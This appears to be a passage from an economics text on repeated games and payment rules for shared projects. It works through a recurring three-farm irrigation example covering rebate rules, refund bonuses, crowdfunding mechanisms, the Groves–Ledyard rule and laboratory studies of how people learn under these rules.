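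Goldlücke and Kranz (2012) proved in *Infinitely repeated games with public monitoring and monetary transfers* that when players can pay each other, simple stationary arrangements can produce every payoff that more complicated public strategies can. These arrangements use "stick-and-carrot" punishments, in which cooperation resumes after the offender has suffered. For the farms, this threat is more believable than ending cooperation forever, which would hurt all three and tempt them to start again.

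At δ = 0.9, the whole arrangement is worth 30 to a farm at the start of a month, before it knows its value for that month. Instead of excluding a farm that refused to pay, the neighbours could let it return the next month for a fine of up to 30. At a fine of 30, the farm would be no better off than if they had excluded it, but the neighbours would receive 15 each and keep getting water.

### When members see only the total

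Payments are harder to design when nobody can tell who did what. Suppose the three farms clear a shared canal and can see only the total income it brings them. Doing e units of work costs a farm e²/2 and adds e to that income, which they split equally. The farms would do best if each did 1 unit of work, leaving each with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But a farm keeps only a third of what it adds, so it does a third of a unit and ends up with 0.28.

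Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no other way of dividing the whole income solves this problem. A member works the efficient amount only if its own share rises by 1 for each extra 1 of income. The shares together can rise by only 1, so this can't be true of two members at once. The group could agree to give up all its income whenever the total falls below 3, which would make each farm do its full unit. But the farms would rather share a disappointing income than destroy it, so the threat works only if an outsider takes the money.

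Repeated interaction can replace the outsider. Suppose each farm does 1 unit, and all of them go back to a third of a unit forever if the total ever falls short. At most, a farm can gain 0.22 once by slacking, and it then loses 0.22 in every later month, so a δ of 1/2 is enough to deter slacking.

This works because the harvest falls short only if someone slacks. Now suppose bad weather can also ruin the harvest. If everyone works, each farm earns 3 a month on average and one harvest in ten fails. A farm that slacks saves 2 but raises the chance of failure to five in ten. If each failure leads to a joint punishment that costs every farm 5 in today's terms, slacking no longer pays, because the expected punishment rises by 0.4 × 5 = 2, which cancels the saving. But hard-working farms also suffer the punishment one month in ten, at an average cost of 0.5. Greater patience doesn't reduce that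 cost, because the punishment must still cost each farm 5 in today's terms to deter slacking.

If the farms could identify which one slacked, that farm could pay a fine to the others and the group would lose nothing. The central condition in Fudenberg and colleagues is therefore that the players can behave so that, for any two of them, no deviation by one has the same effect on the odds of each public outcome as a deviation by the other. The canal fails this test because the harvest looks the same whichever farm slacks. Public reports of private values are easier to deal with, because a farm that lies changes the pattern of only its own reports. According to Aoyagi's *Efficient Collusion in Repeated Auctions with Communication* (2007), the folk theorem covers such reports if values are independent.

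Roy Radner showed that partners who see only the joint result can still be fully efficient if they care only about their long-run average payoff. They lose nothing by waiting for overwhelming evidence of shirking before punishing anyone, whereas partners who discount the future have to act sooner and on weaker evidence.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, compare the players' impatience with how much information per player the public signal can carry. If impatience is large by comparison, every equilibrium is close to one in which players follow their short-term interests. A single total gives very little information about each member of a group of a hundred, so such a group would need either far more patience than three farms or separate records for each member.

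### Quotas, credits and a penalty for changing one's story

Some groups can't or don't want to use cash. In 2007, Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proposed limiting how often a member may make each report, so that the member's reports over many decisions match the known odds. Suppose a repair is worth 40 to each farm one month in ten. If each farm has a quota of ten claims of 40 per 100 months, a farm that wastes a claim in an ordinary month may not have one left when it needs the water.

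The quota forces some errors, because a farm's value will rarely be 40 in exactly ten months out of 100. On average the farm misreports in about 2.4 of the 100 months. If the quota were instead one claim in each ten-month period, it would misreport in about 7 of every 100 months, so linking more decisions makes the errors less frequent. But someone has to know the true odds to set the quota, and a farm whose needs change still has to follow the old one.

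*Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015) studies the best rule for a designer who can reward honest reports only with later allocations, when the recipient's value tends to persist from one period to the next. Efficiency falls over time, unlike when the designer can use money. The recipient may end up in permanent poverty or at the opposite extreme, and the rule performs worse the more persistent the value is.

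Virtual currency lets members choose when to use their claims. Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, analyses a simple version for an object that only one person can use at a time. Everyone starts with a budget of credits. In each round, the highest bidder gets the object and loses the credits they bid. Credits are worth nothing at the end, so spending them only reduces a member's chance of winning later.

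Csóka proved that over many rounds, a player with 1/n of the credits can secure about 1/n of the value that efficient allocation would create among n people whose needs follow the same odds as that player's. This holds even if all the others collude. Suppose three farms with equal credits share a mobile pump, which each urgently needs one month in ten and has no use for otherwise. Taking turns would give a farm the pump in a third of its urgent months, while Csóka's result guarantees it as much value as having the pump in about 90% of them.

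If the values are bounded, the shortfall from the guarantee grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. In any equilibrium over a long horizon, no other way of allocating the object could raise every player's payoff by more than 28.3%. In Csóka's earlier points system, players report the odds of their values, whereas here each player needs to know only their own odds and never reports them. The proof treats a player's rivals as a single opponent holding their combined credits. This works under the first-price rule because a winning rival pays exactly the highest rival bid, however the rivals divide their credits.

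*Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, 2023) uses successive reports to check each other. In the paper's setting, households with solar panels should pay for all the electricity they use, but the meter shows only their use minus what the panels produce. Each household reports a figure for its full use, which can't be lower than the meter reading. It pays for the amount it reports, plus a penalty of r times the change since its last report.

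If a household's true use is constant and the meter reveals all of it with probability p in each of T rounds, otherwise showing zero, honesty is best when r is at least

(1 − (1 − p)^T) / (p − p(1 − p)^(T−1)).

With p = 1/2, the formula above gives 3 for two rounds and about 2 for twelve. A household that hides its use risks a jump in its reports when the meter later reveals the true amount, and this is more likely to happen in a longer game. When several members share a cost in proportion to their reports, it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly if r is at least the formula's value times the average share of the cost per unit of use. If three farms each run a pump for 20 hours a month and split a bill of 30, a penalty of about 1 for each hour of change is enough over a year.

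Honest members never pay the penalty, so the rule doesn't disturb their budget. But it doesn't suit the monthly repair, because a farm whose value really drops from 20 to 4 would pay 16r for reporting the drop honestly. The rule also assumes a utility that can collect the penalty. Farms with no outside enforcer would have to enforce it, like any other payment, by threatening to stop cooperating.

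### What else repetition makes possible

The promises that sustain honest reporting within a group can also sustain collusion against outsiders. Aoyagi reports that Japan's Fair Trade Commission warned 928 firms in 33 cases of bid-rigging in public procurement in 2001. In Aoyagi's model of repeated auctions, the bidders first tell each other their values. The one with the highest value then bids the lowest price the seller will accept, while the others stay out.

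Every bidder would like to exaggerate how much the item is worth to them, so a bidder who wins must sit out one or more of the next auctions instead of paying the other bidders. With three or more bidders, patient ones can get close to the best possible result, because a third bidder can absorb the gains and losses that keep another bidder honest. With two bidders, one's gain is the other's loss, which can limit what they achieve. Csóka's collusion-proof payments protect honest members of a group from the other members, but in these auctions the collusion harms the seller, who is not a member.

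A seller can sometimes benefit from the bidders' pact. *Mechanism Design with Tacit Collusion* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Chung, 2002) compares bidders who can talk before each auction with bidders who can't. It proposes that the seller hold an auction only if every bidder pays an entry fee, which makes the auction itself a shared good. The bids then go to the other bidders instead of the seller.

Bidders who can't talk will coordinate on paying the fee every time, since a single refusal would end the auctions. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.9, the seller can charge each about 0.32 a period and collect 95% of the possible gains, compared with 62% in the best one-off auction. Bidders who can talk can compare values and pay only when the object is worth enough to them, so the seller can't exploit them this way.

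Repetition also weakens the guarantee that honesty is a dominant strategy, because a dominant strategy must be best against every plan the others might follow, even a foolish one. Suppose the farms use the pivot payment every month, and a farm's two neighbours plan to report honestly until that farm first reports a low value, and then to block every repair. If the farm's value is low this month and it reports honestly, it loses all its later water. If it claims a high value, it loses an average of 1 this month, but it can expect 1.5 a month from then on if it keeps claiming a high value. At δ = 0.9 that future is worth 13.5, so the farm should lie.

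A rule that forces everyone to contribute a little can make voluntary cooperation harder. *Minimum Contribution Requirement in an Infinitely Repeated Public Goods Game* (İriş, 2025) studies groups that agree on a high contribution and return to selfish contributions forever if anyone gives less. A compulsory minimum helps cooperation by limiting how much a cheating member can save. But it also weakens the punishment, since everyone must still give the minimum after cooperation breaks down. In İriş's calculations, the second effect was always larger.

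For example, suppose three members each get a benefit of 9 ln G from total contributions of G. Contributing 9 each is best for the group, but selfish members would give 3 each. The group can sustain contributions of 9 each if δ is at least 0.58 with no minimum contribution, or at least 0.75 with a minimum of 6 each.

That is a poor reason to reject minimum contributions altogether. If cooperation breaks down, the minimum of 6 raises each member's payoff from 16.8 to 20.0 a period, compared with 20.7 under full cooperation. A group with a δ between 0.58 and 0.75 gives up at most 0.7 per member by adopting the minimum, while a group that would otherwise contribute selfishly gains 3.2. İriş also assumes that members are identical and that the only punishment is a return to selfish giving. If members could shut a cheat out of the benefit entirely, as the farms can when they control the water,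 a minimum contribution would not weaken the punishment.

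## Rebates and refunds on pledges towards a fixed cost

A group can also ask its members for money without asking what a project is worth to each of them. The pledge rule from the Tokyo experiments is a provision-point mechanism, which refunds everyone if the pledges fall short of a fixed cost. The Tokyo players paid their pledges in full when the project went ahead, but other versions return any excess or spend it on something else.

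Marks and Croson (1998), in *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good*, describe a power company in New York State that in 1995 invited customers to pay a fixed extra charge on their bills for a year. The company would build an environmentally friendly energy project if enough customers joined, and return the money otherwise. Such a scheme needs someone trustworthy to hold the money, but it doesn't need anyone with the power to bill members who haven't agreed to pay.

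### Dividing the excess

Suppose that in a month with two high farms, the repair is worth 20, 20 and 4 to the farms, and they pledge 16, 14 and 3 towards its cost of 30. The pledges exceed the cost by 3. The table shows what each farm pays under four rules.

| Rule | Farm pledging 16 | Farm pledging 14 | Farm pledging 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rebate | 16 | 14 | 3 |
| Equal rebate | 15 | 13 | 2 |
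| Proportional rebate | 14.5 | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| Uniform price cap | 13.5 | 13.5 | 3 |

With a proportional rebate, everyone pays the same fraction of their pledge, here 30/33. With a uniform price cap, each farm pays its pledge or a maximum payment p, whichever is smaller. The payments must add up to exactly the cost, so 2p + 3 = 30 and p = 13.5.

Li (2015), in *Private Provision of Public Goods*, studies this cap alongside a stricter rule, the uniform price auction, in which everyone who pays is charged the same price. With three farms, the price can only be 10, 15 or 30. A price of 10 requires all three farms to have pledged at least 10, a price of 15 requires two to have pledged at least 15, and a price of 30 requires one to have pledged at least 30. Here only two farms pledged 10 or more, only one pledged 15 or more, and none pledged 30, so there is no repair even though the pledges exceed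 the cost. If the second farm had pledged 15, the two high farms would have paid 15 each and the low farm nothing.

Neither the proportional rebate nor the cap makes honest pledging a farm's best choice. If the second farm had pledged 11, the total would have been exactly 30 and it would have paid 11, saving 1.7 under the proportional rebate and 2.5 under the cap. The incentive to underpledge would be stronger if the farms pledged their full values of 20, 20 and 4. A farm with a value of 20 would then pay 13.6 under the proportional rebate or 13 under the cap, but it could cut its pledge to 6 and pay only 6. Rebates under pivot payments avoid this problem because they don't depend on the member's own report.

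Pledges that add up to exactly 30 are an equilibrium if no farm pledges more than its value, because a farm that gave less would lose the repair. Li cites a 1989 proof by Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman that, when members know each other's values, only such outcomes pass a strict test of equilibrium. The proof predicts the total but not how the farms split it. Pledges of 16, 11 and 3 qualify, as do pledges of 13, 13 and 4, and each high farm would like the other to give more. It is also an ordinary Nash equilibrium for nobody to pledge, since no farm would pay 30 alone for a benefit of 20.

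Dividing a larger project among several groups tempts members to free-ride on the other groups as well as on their own. *Assessing a Provision Game for Two Units of a Public Good* (Liu, Swallow and Anderson, 2011) considers a community that wants to protect two fields as wildlife habitat and makes one group responsible for each, although everyone benefits from both.

The rebate rules differ in how much more a member pays for pledging an extra unit once the pledges cover the project. If the second farm pledges 15 instead of 14, it pays 1 more without a rebate, 0.67 more with an equal rebate, 0.51 more with a proportional one and nothing more under the cap. Marks and Croson conjectured that groups would give more when this extra payment was lower.

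### Experiments with rebate rules

Marks and Croson tested three rules for handling contributions above a project's cost, each on four groups of five people. The groups stayed together for 25 rounds. Each person had 55 tokens a round, and the project cost 125 tokens and was worth 50 to each member. One rule wasted the excess and another returned it in proportion to contributions. The third, a "utilization" rebate, spent it on more of a shared good, and each excess token was worth 0.4 to every member.

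Groups funded the project slightly more than half the time under all three rules, although it was worth twice its cost. The differences between the rules were not significant, but with four groups per rule, only a large difference would have been detectable. Group contributions averaged close to 125 with no rebate and with the proportional rebate, and were significantly higher with the utilization rebate. The higher contributions didn't lead to more funded projects because they also varied more from round to round. The share of individual contributions that were exactly 25, an equal split of the cost, was 51% with no rebate, 28% with the proportional rebate and 7% with the utilization rebate.

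Repetition brought the totals closer to 125 under every rule, quickly at first and then more slowly. Contributions did not steadily decline as they do in the linear public goods game, probably because a member who gives less here may lose the project.

Li ran two experiments, each with 60 people and 25 rounds for each rule. In the first experiment, the project cost 30 and everyone knew the whole set of values. One part had groups of five who all valued the project at 10, and another had groups of ten whose values ranged from 4 to 12. In the second experiment, the project cost 36 and groups of ten had private values between 4 and 12. Li reshuffled the groups or the values each round so that people couldn't settle into fixed shares. For the last 20 rounds, the table gives the percentage of rounds in which groups funded the project, with the average total contribution in brackets.

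| Rule | Equal values, cost 30 | Unequal values, cost 30 | Private values, cost 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rebate | 46% (29.0) | 58% (30.5) | 58% (36.2) |
| Proportional rebate | 60% (30.0) | 65% (31.3) | 54% (36.5) |
| Uniform price cap | 59% (30.9) | 71% (32.2) | 69% (38.0) |
| Uniform price auction | 43% (36.0) | 40% (43.8) | 35% (50.7) |

The uniform price auction attracted the highest pledges but usually funded the fewest projects, because often no single price fit the pledges. The cap did better than no rebate in all three settings. Its advantage over the proportional rebate is less certain. The two were close when people knew each other's values, and with private values the 15-point gap was borderline statistically significant.

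These tests probably overstate the precision of the results, because they count every round as a separate observation even though the same ten people played all the rounds in a session. People always played without a rebate first, so some of the improvement under the other rules may come from practice.

Li's theory predicts that rebates matter more when values are private, because groups then can't know in advance how much to pledge. In an example from work by Sean Gailmard and Thomas Palfrey, a project costs 102, and each of three people values it at 29, 45 or 90 with equal chance. Suppose people with the top value pledge 60 and everyone else pledges 21. The project is then funded if at least one person has the top value, because 60 + 21 + 21 = 102. The table shows what a person with the top value can expect from pledging 60 or 21.

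| Rule | Pledges 60 | Pledges 21 |
|---|---|---|
| No rebate | 30 | 38.3 |
| Proportional rebate | 40.3 | 39.0 |
| Uniform price cap | 41.6 | 38.3 |

The plan is an equilibrium with either rebate but not without one, because the person would then do better to pledge 21 and hope that someone else has a high value. It gives the group an average surplus of 59.3, compared with 55.4 in the best equilibrium without a rebate and 62.6 if the group always decided efficiently. In Li's experiment, people with the highest value pledged 6.2 on average under the cap, compared with 5.4 without a rebate.

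Li's groups contributed less after they had succeeded. With private values, groups that had funded the project in all of the previous five rounds contributed about 8 less than groups that had failed in all five, other things being equal. When people try to pay as little as possible, their combined contributions therefore tend to stay close to the cost and often fall just short of it.

People who pledge only once may be much more generous. In *Rebate Rules in Threshold Public Good Provision*, Spencer, Swallow and colleagues (2008) divided 270 students into six groups of 45, each with its own rebate rule, and gave each student $6 and a single chance to pledge. The project was worth between $1.50 and $4.50 to each student, and $135 in total to each group. The students did not know the cost, which was between $41 and $48, so they could not simply offer an equal share.

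Every group funded its project, pledging between $121 and $188. With the proportional rebate, pledges came to 99% of the group's total value, compared with about 45% in Li's private-value experiment. Differences in design may explain much of this gap. Spencer and colleagues' students could pledge their full value and expect to pay only about a third of it, because the project was worth roughly three times its cost. They also had no later rounds in which to learn that a smaller pledge would be enough.

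The other five rules distributed the excess by lottery. In one, a single person won all of it, with chances proportional to pledges, and the group pledged the full $188. Another lottery gave every member an equal chance, even those who had pledged nothing, so on average it worked like an equal rebate. Pledges under this rule roughly matched the group's total value but hardly depended on how much each person valued the project. Only the proportional rebate passed the test of honest pledging by individuals. People pledged an estimated $0.77 more for each extra dollar of value, though this estimate was imprecise.

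Groups may also do better when members can show each other what they gave. Hamaguchi (2004), in *Does Observation of Others Affect People's Cooperative Behavior?*, had students in Kyoto play a threshold game in both fixed and changing groups, with no refunds when a group missed the threshold. In one treatment, players could announce before contributing that they would reveal their contribution afterwards. This option significantly increased cooperation under the utilization rebate but had no clear effect without a rebate.

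### Bonuses when a collection fails

A rebate matters only if the group reaches its target, so it can't help a group whose members pledge nothing because they all expect failure. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that people who pledged should be paid if the collection fails.

Suppose an organizer asks the two high farms for 15 each and promises to pay 2 to a farm that accepts if the other refuses. Accepting earns a farm 20 − 15 = 5 if the other accepts and 2 if the other refuses, while refusing earns nothing in either case. Accepting is therefore a dominant strategy, and the organizer never has to pay the bonus. Without the bonus, a farm that expects the other to refuse gains nothing by accepting, so both may refuse.

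This works because the repair needs both payments. If the organizer made the same offer to three high farms and needed only two to accept, a farm that expected the other two to accept would do better to refuse and get free water.

Robertas Zubrickas extended the idea in 2014 to pledges of any size, with a bonus proportional to the pledge. With a 20% bonus, a farm that pledges 10 when nobody else pledges gets 12 back, so everyone giving nothing is no longer an equilibrium. A farm can earn more by pledging more, as long as the total stays below 30.

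A total just below 30 isn't an equilibrium either. A farm prefers to let the collection fail only if its pledge plus the bonus is at least its value for the repair. If this were true of all three farms, their pledges plus bonuses would add up to at least 44, the total value of the repair. But pledges totalling less than 30, plus the 20% bonus, come to less than 36, so at least one farm gains by adding the missing amount.

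The bonus also narrows the range of possible cost shares, because a high farm that pledged more than 16.67 would prefer the collection to fail. At a bonus of 46.7%, the only equilibrium payments are 13.6, 13.6 and 2.7, which are proportional to the farms' values. With a larger bonus, at least one farm would always prefer failure, so the group could never fund the repair.

The argument assumes that the farms know each other's values and that the project is worth its cost. In a month with three low farms, the repair is worth only 12, and each farm can pledge almost 10 just to collect the bonus. With a 20% bonus, the organizer pays almost 6 in total. The repair isn't worth its cost in half of all months, so a monthly scheme would need a regular source of money for bonuses. The scheme could also attract members who only want the bonus, unless the organizer knows which projects are worthwhile.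 In laboratory experiments that Timothy Cason and Zubrickas published in 2017, groups funded the good more often when contributors received a bonus if funding failed.

### Which demands on a rebate conflict

Some people care whether a rebate is fair, as well as what it encourages members to do. Rouault and Zoroğlu (2025), in *Designing Rebate Rules in Public Goods Provision*, list requirements that a good rebate rule might meet and ask which can be met together. They take the pledges as given and allow a project to have several versions at different costs. The group builds the most expensive version the pledges cover, and the rule divides the leftover money.

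One requirement is equal treatment, which means that members who pledge the same amount get the same rebate. Another is that when a member who already pledges at least the average cost per person pledges more, the rule must return the whole increase unless the extra money pays for a better version of the project.

Rouault and Zoroğlu prove that no rule can meet both demands. The pledges of 16, 14 and 3 show why returning every increase is hard. The total would have been exactly 30 if the first farm had pledged 13, or if the second had pledged 11, so the rule must return at least 3 to each of them for its higher pledge. But the excess is only 3, so the rule fails here even without the demand for equal treatment.

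A further requirement is that a member who would get money back in a smaller group must still get something back when the group grows. Ordinary refunds conflict with this requirement. If two farms pledge 20 and 10 separately towards a pump repair, each collection fails and each farm gets its money back. If they pledge together, they cover the repair exactly and neither gets anything back. The farms have little reason to complain about losing the refund, because they now have a working pump.

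Rouault and Zoroğlu conclude that only a rule with no rebates can meet both this demand and equal treatment. That is slightly too strong. A rule could also meet both by splitting the excess equally if the group has funded the most expensive version, and returning nothing otherwise. But contributors would then lose their money when a collection failed, which few people would accept.

They then weaken the demands. A rebate may disappear when a larger group funds a better version, and a member who pledges more must get back only part of the increase. Their proposed rule gives rebates only to members who pledge more than the average cost, in proportion to how far their pledges exceed it:

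rebate = (pledge − average cost) × (total excess) / (sum of all amounts above the average cost).

The average cost of the repair is 10 per farm. The two high farms pledged 6 and 4 more than this, or 10 in total. Pledges exceed the cost of the repair by 3, which is 30% of that 10, so each high farm gets back 30% of what it pledged above the average. These rebates are 1.8 and 1.2, and the three farms pay 14.2, 12.8 and 3.

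This rule returns the whole excess and treats equal pledges equally. A higher pledge by one member never lowers another's rebate, and nobody who pledges more ends up paying less. If the second farm raises its pledge from 14 to 15, it gets back 0.62 of the increase, compared with 0.49 under the proportional rebate.

Rouault and Zoroğlu also prove that this is the only rule that satisfies equal treatment, full return of the excess, protection of other members' rebates and their weakened demand about increases. But the weakened demand requires exactly the fraction of an increase that their rule pays, so the result supports the rule less independently than it first appears. The uniform price cap fails this demand because a farm that raises its pledge from 11 to 13 gets nothing back, although a farm already above the cap gets back all of any increase.

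The threshold rule doesn't ensure honest pledges, since the second farm would still save 1.8 by pledging 11. Rouault and Zoroğlu leave it to later experiments to test whether people would pledge more under their rule.

### Building part of the project

Honest pledging can be a dominant strategy if a group can build part of a project. Cheng, Deng and Quan (2025), in *Optimal Mechanism Design for Crowdfunding of Public Goods*, assume that spending f on a project with a full cost of c gives each member the fraction f/c of its full value. Members pledge up to a limit that the organizer sets, and the organizer invests more when the total of the pledges is higher. If b_i is member i's pledge, then i pays

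g_i = (b_i / c) × f(b_i, b_−i) − (1/c) × ∫ f(t, b_−i) dt,

with the integral running from 0 to b_i. In effect, a member pays for each additional piece of the project at the lowest pledge that would have brought that piece about. This extends the logic of the second-price auction. A member who values the full project at 16 wants every piece priced below 16 and none priced above it, and a pledge of 16 gets exactly those pieces. A member whose value exceeds the limit does best to pledge the limit.

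For two members, let s be the amount by which their limits together exceed the cost. Cheng and colleagues' rule then invests

f = c × (b_1 + b_2 − c) / s

when the pledges exceed the cost, and nothing otherwise. Suppose two farms share a project costing 30, each can pledge up to 20, and their values are 20 and 16. Then s = 10, and the farms build 60% of the project for 18. The first farm pays 10.2 and the second 7.8, which adds up to exactly 18. The second farm's payoff is 9.6 − 7.8 = 1.8. If it pledged 20, they would build the whole project, but it would pay 15 for something worth 16 and gain only 1. If it pledged 12, it would also gain only 1.

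This rule balances the budget, gives participants a reason to join and makes honesty a dominant strategy, but it is not efficient. The whole project is worth 36 and costs 30, so the farms should build all of it and gain 6. Building 60% gives them only 3.6.

For two members, Cheng and colleagues prove that their rule maximizes the expected investment, assuming that higher values are never more likely than lower ones. An organizer who wants the greatest surplus for the members might choose a different rule. If the organizer's limits are both 15, s is zero, and the farms either build the whole project and pay 15 each or build nothing, as in Li's uniform price auction with two members.

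This all-or-nothing version can raise more than partial building. If two members' values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the full cost, limits of half the cost lead to an average investment of 25% of the cost. Limits equal to the full cost allow much more partial building but lead to an average investment of 17%.

Cheng and colleagues also give a truthful rule for larger groups, but the budget is harder to cover when the project needs every member's money. Suppose three farms can each pledge up to 12 towards a cost of 30, so that no two can pay for it. The charges add up exactly to the investment only if the fraction built is the square of (b_1 + b_2 + b_3 − 30)/6. If the pledges total 33, halfway between the cost and the maximum of 36, the farms build a quarter of the project instead of half. With ten members who are all needed, the exponent rises from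 two to nine, and pledges halfway to the maximum would build only 0.2% of the project.

The rule also needs a project whose benefit grows in proportion to the money spent. That is plausible for acres of protected land or metres of lined canal, but a pump that is 60% repaired may deliver no water.

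## Payment rules for groups that learn by repeating

When values can vary smoothly, a rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy usually either sends money out of the group or leaves some worthwhile projects unbuilt. A group that decides repeatedly can instead use a rule under which a member's best message depends on what the others send, as long as the rule has a Nash equilibrium with an efficient decision and a balanced budget.

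Members don't know each other's values, so they can't work out this equilibrium in advance. They have to find it by sending a message, seeing the result and adjusting. Under most of these rules members ask for an amount and never report a value, so honesty is hardly an issue. The important questions are whether people's adjustments lead to the equilibrium, how long that takes and what happens along the way.

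### Charging members for differing from the average

These rules suit decisions about how much to provide. Suppose the three farms rent a larger pump at 12 an hour and choose how long to run it each month. Once it has run for y hours, another hour is worth 13 − y to farm 1, 10 − y to farm 2 and 7 − y to farm 3. At six hours these values are 7, 4 and 1, which add up to the hourly cost of 12. Six hours is therefore efficient and gives the group a surplus of 54.

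Each farm requests some hours, and the pump runs for the total. If the farms split the bill equally, each pays 4 an hour, so they want totals of 9, 6 and 3 hours. Suppose each farm expects its neighbours to repeat last month's requests. If nobody asked for anything last month, the farms ask for 9, 6 and 3, and the pump runs for 18 hours. The following month, each farm asks for nothing, because its neighbours together asked for at least as much as it wants. The pump keeps alternating between 18 hours and none. In the only equilibrium, farm 1 asks for 9 hours and the others ask for none, which is three hours too many.

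In 1996 the economist Josef Falkinger proposed taxing members who give less than the average of the others and subsidizing those who give more. The taxes and subsidies add up to zero because the members' gaps from the others' averages cancel out. In the standard public goods game, a member gets back 0.4 for each token given. A tax and subsidy of 0.75 per token raises that return to 1.15, so giving everything is a dominant strategy. Any rate above 0.6 has the same effect. In laboratory experiments that Falkinger, Ernst Fehr, Simon Gächter and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer published in 2000, the rule led to an immediate and large shift in contributions towards the efficient level.

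Falkinger's rule is simple, but it depends on members having similar values. With four members, a rate of 0.75 makes each pay a quarter of the total cost. If one player gives 20 tokens and the others average 10, that player gets back 0.75 of the 10-token difference, or 7.5, and pays 12.5, a quarter of the 50 tokens given. With n members, a rate of (n − 1)/n splits the cost equally, which is the arrangement under which the farms swung between 18 hours and none.

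In 1977 Theodore Groves and John Ledyard published a rule that keeps the equal split but adds a penalty for differing from the others. If c is the cost per unit, y the total of all requests and m_i member i's request, member i pays

c y / n + (k/2) × [ ((n − 1)/n) × (m_i − μ_i)² − σ_i² ].

Here μ_i is the average of the others' requests, and the organizer chooses the number k to set the strength of the penalty. The last term, σ_i², measures the spread of the others' requests. It is the sum of their squared distances from μ_i, divided by n − 2, so the group needs at least three members.

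Take k = 6. In equilibrium the farms request 2.5, 2 and 1.5 hours, which add up to the efficient six.

| Farm | Request | Equal share of the bill | Penalty or refund | Total payment | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 24 | +0.75 | 24.75 | 60 |
| 2 | 2 | 24 | −1.50 | 22.50 | 42 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 24 | +0.75 | 24.75 | 24 |

The budget balances no matter what the farms request, because the penalties and the refunds σ_i² always have the same total. Each farm's refund depends only on the other farms' requests, so it doesn't distort the farm's own choice.

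The equilibrium is efficient because each farm asks for more hours until the value of the last hour equals its price of 4 plus its extra penalty. The extra penalty is 3 an hour for farm 1, zero for farm 2 and −3 for farm 3. The extra penalties always sum to zero because the members' gaps from the others' averages sum to zero. The farms' values for the last hour must therefore add up to 12, which is the condition for efficiency.

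Farm 3 pays 24.75 for a benefit of 24, so it would be better off if the group never rented the pump. The rule guarantees neither willing participation nor dominant strategies.

### Why a strong penalty makes requests settle

Under the equal split, each farm cuts its request by a full hour for every extra hour its neighbours ask for, and because all three farms do this at once, the total overshoots. The penalty counteracts this response by charging farms for requests that differ from their neighbours'. With k = 6, a farm instead raises its request by 0.2 hours when a neighbour asks for an extra hour. If the farms start from zero and always respond to last month's requests, the pump runs for 3.6, 5.0, 5.6 and then 5.8 hours, approaching six.

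For these farms, such adjustments settle down if k is above 0.75. If k is above 3, every farm's best request rises when the others' requests do. Economists call such a game supermodular, and this property helps many kinds of learning settle down, including slow or erratic ones. At exactly 3, a farm's best request doesn't depend on its neighbours' requests, so it has a dominant strategy. But that works only because the three farms' values all fall at the same rate and the organizer knows this rate. To choose a k large enough for requests to settle down, the organizer needs only an upper limit on how fast values fall.

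The calculation also assumes that the farms are short-sighted. Suppose farm 1 notices that its neighbours follow its requests, and asks for 3 hours every month instead of 2.5. The neighbours' requests gradually rise too, and the pump ends up running for 6.75 hours. Farm 1 gains about 0.56 a month, while the group loses 0.84. A penalty can lead short-sighted members to settle on the efficient amount, but it doesn't stop a far-sighted member from steering the group away from it.

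### How people adjust in the laboratory

*Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy 2005; journal version 2006) compared five rules to see how people adjust in practice, and found the general pivot payment to be the most efficient. Groups of five students at the California Institute of Technology used the same rule for 50 rounds, with four groups per rule. The students' values were private and never changed. An on-screen calculator showed what each student would earn for any combination of messages they typed in.

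Healy compared the students' choices with two predictions. The first was that they would play the equilibrium of the single-round game, and the second was that they would choose their best response to the others' average message over the last few rounds. The second prediction fit better overall. Averaging over five rounds worked best, although any average of two to ten rounds did nearly as well. The evidence comes mostly from rules under which play never settled, because the two predictions are the same once a group has settled into an equilibrium.

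The other four rules performed much as this kind of learning would suggest:

- With voluntary contributions, students soon gave almost nothing, except for the one who valued the good enough to buy some alone.
- With an equal split of the bill, groups bought too much, and requests didn't converge in any regular way.
- With the Groves–Ledyard rule, requests quickly approached the efficient equilibrium. The penalty was 100, when a penalty of 30 would have been enough for convergence.
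- A 1981 rule by Mark Walker has an efficient equilibrium, but requests never settled. Groups often ended up with less than if they had bought nothing.

The pivot payment won even though only about 54% of messages were fully truthful and no group decision out of 200 had all five students telling the truth. Most of the lies barely changed the amount bought, because the students chose messages that did as well as the truth against the others' recent behaviour. The values in the experiment also favoured the rule. If everyone had been honest, the pivot charges would have used up less than 1% of what the group had, whereas in the monthly repair they took a third of the three farms' surplus.

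Healy reports that, in earlier experiments, Yan Chen and Charles Plott found rapid convergence under the Groves–Ledyard rule when the penalty was large. In *Learning and Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision*, Chen and Fang-Fang Tang (1998) concluded that a rule can have an efficient equilibrium, a balanced budget and willing participation in theory and still perform poorly. To work well, it must also make straying from the equilibrium costly and avoid amplifying small mistakes. Models in which people repeat choices that have paid off fit their data better than a model in which people respond to the history of others' choices. If that is how people learn, they will learn slowly when several messages earn nearly the same amount.

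### Personal prices

Some rules aim to make everyone better off, unlike the Groves–Ledyard rule, which made farm 3 worse off. They build on a 1919 proposal by the economist Erik Lindahl, in which each member pays a personal price per unit equal to the value they place on the last unit. At six hours, the three farms would pay 7, 4 and 1 an hour, for totals of 42, 24 and 6, and each would gain 18. All three would ask for six hours at these prices. But the organizer needs to know the farms' values to set the prices, and each farm has an incentive to understate its own.

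Walker's rule avoids asking members for their values by basing each member's price on the others' requests. The members sit in a circle, and each one's price per unit is an equal share of the unit cost, plus the request of the member two places along, minus the request of the next member. If the farms request 3, 0 and 3 hours, farm 1 pays 4 + 3 − 0 = 7 an hour, farm 2 pays 4 + 3 − 3 = 4, and farm 3 pays 4 + 0 − 3 = 1. These are the Lindahl prices, and the requests are an equilibrium. The prices always add up to 12, so the budget balances even when the farms are far from equilibrium.

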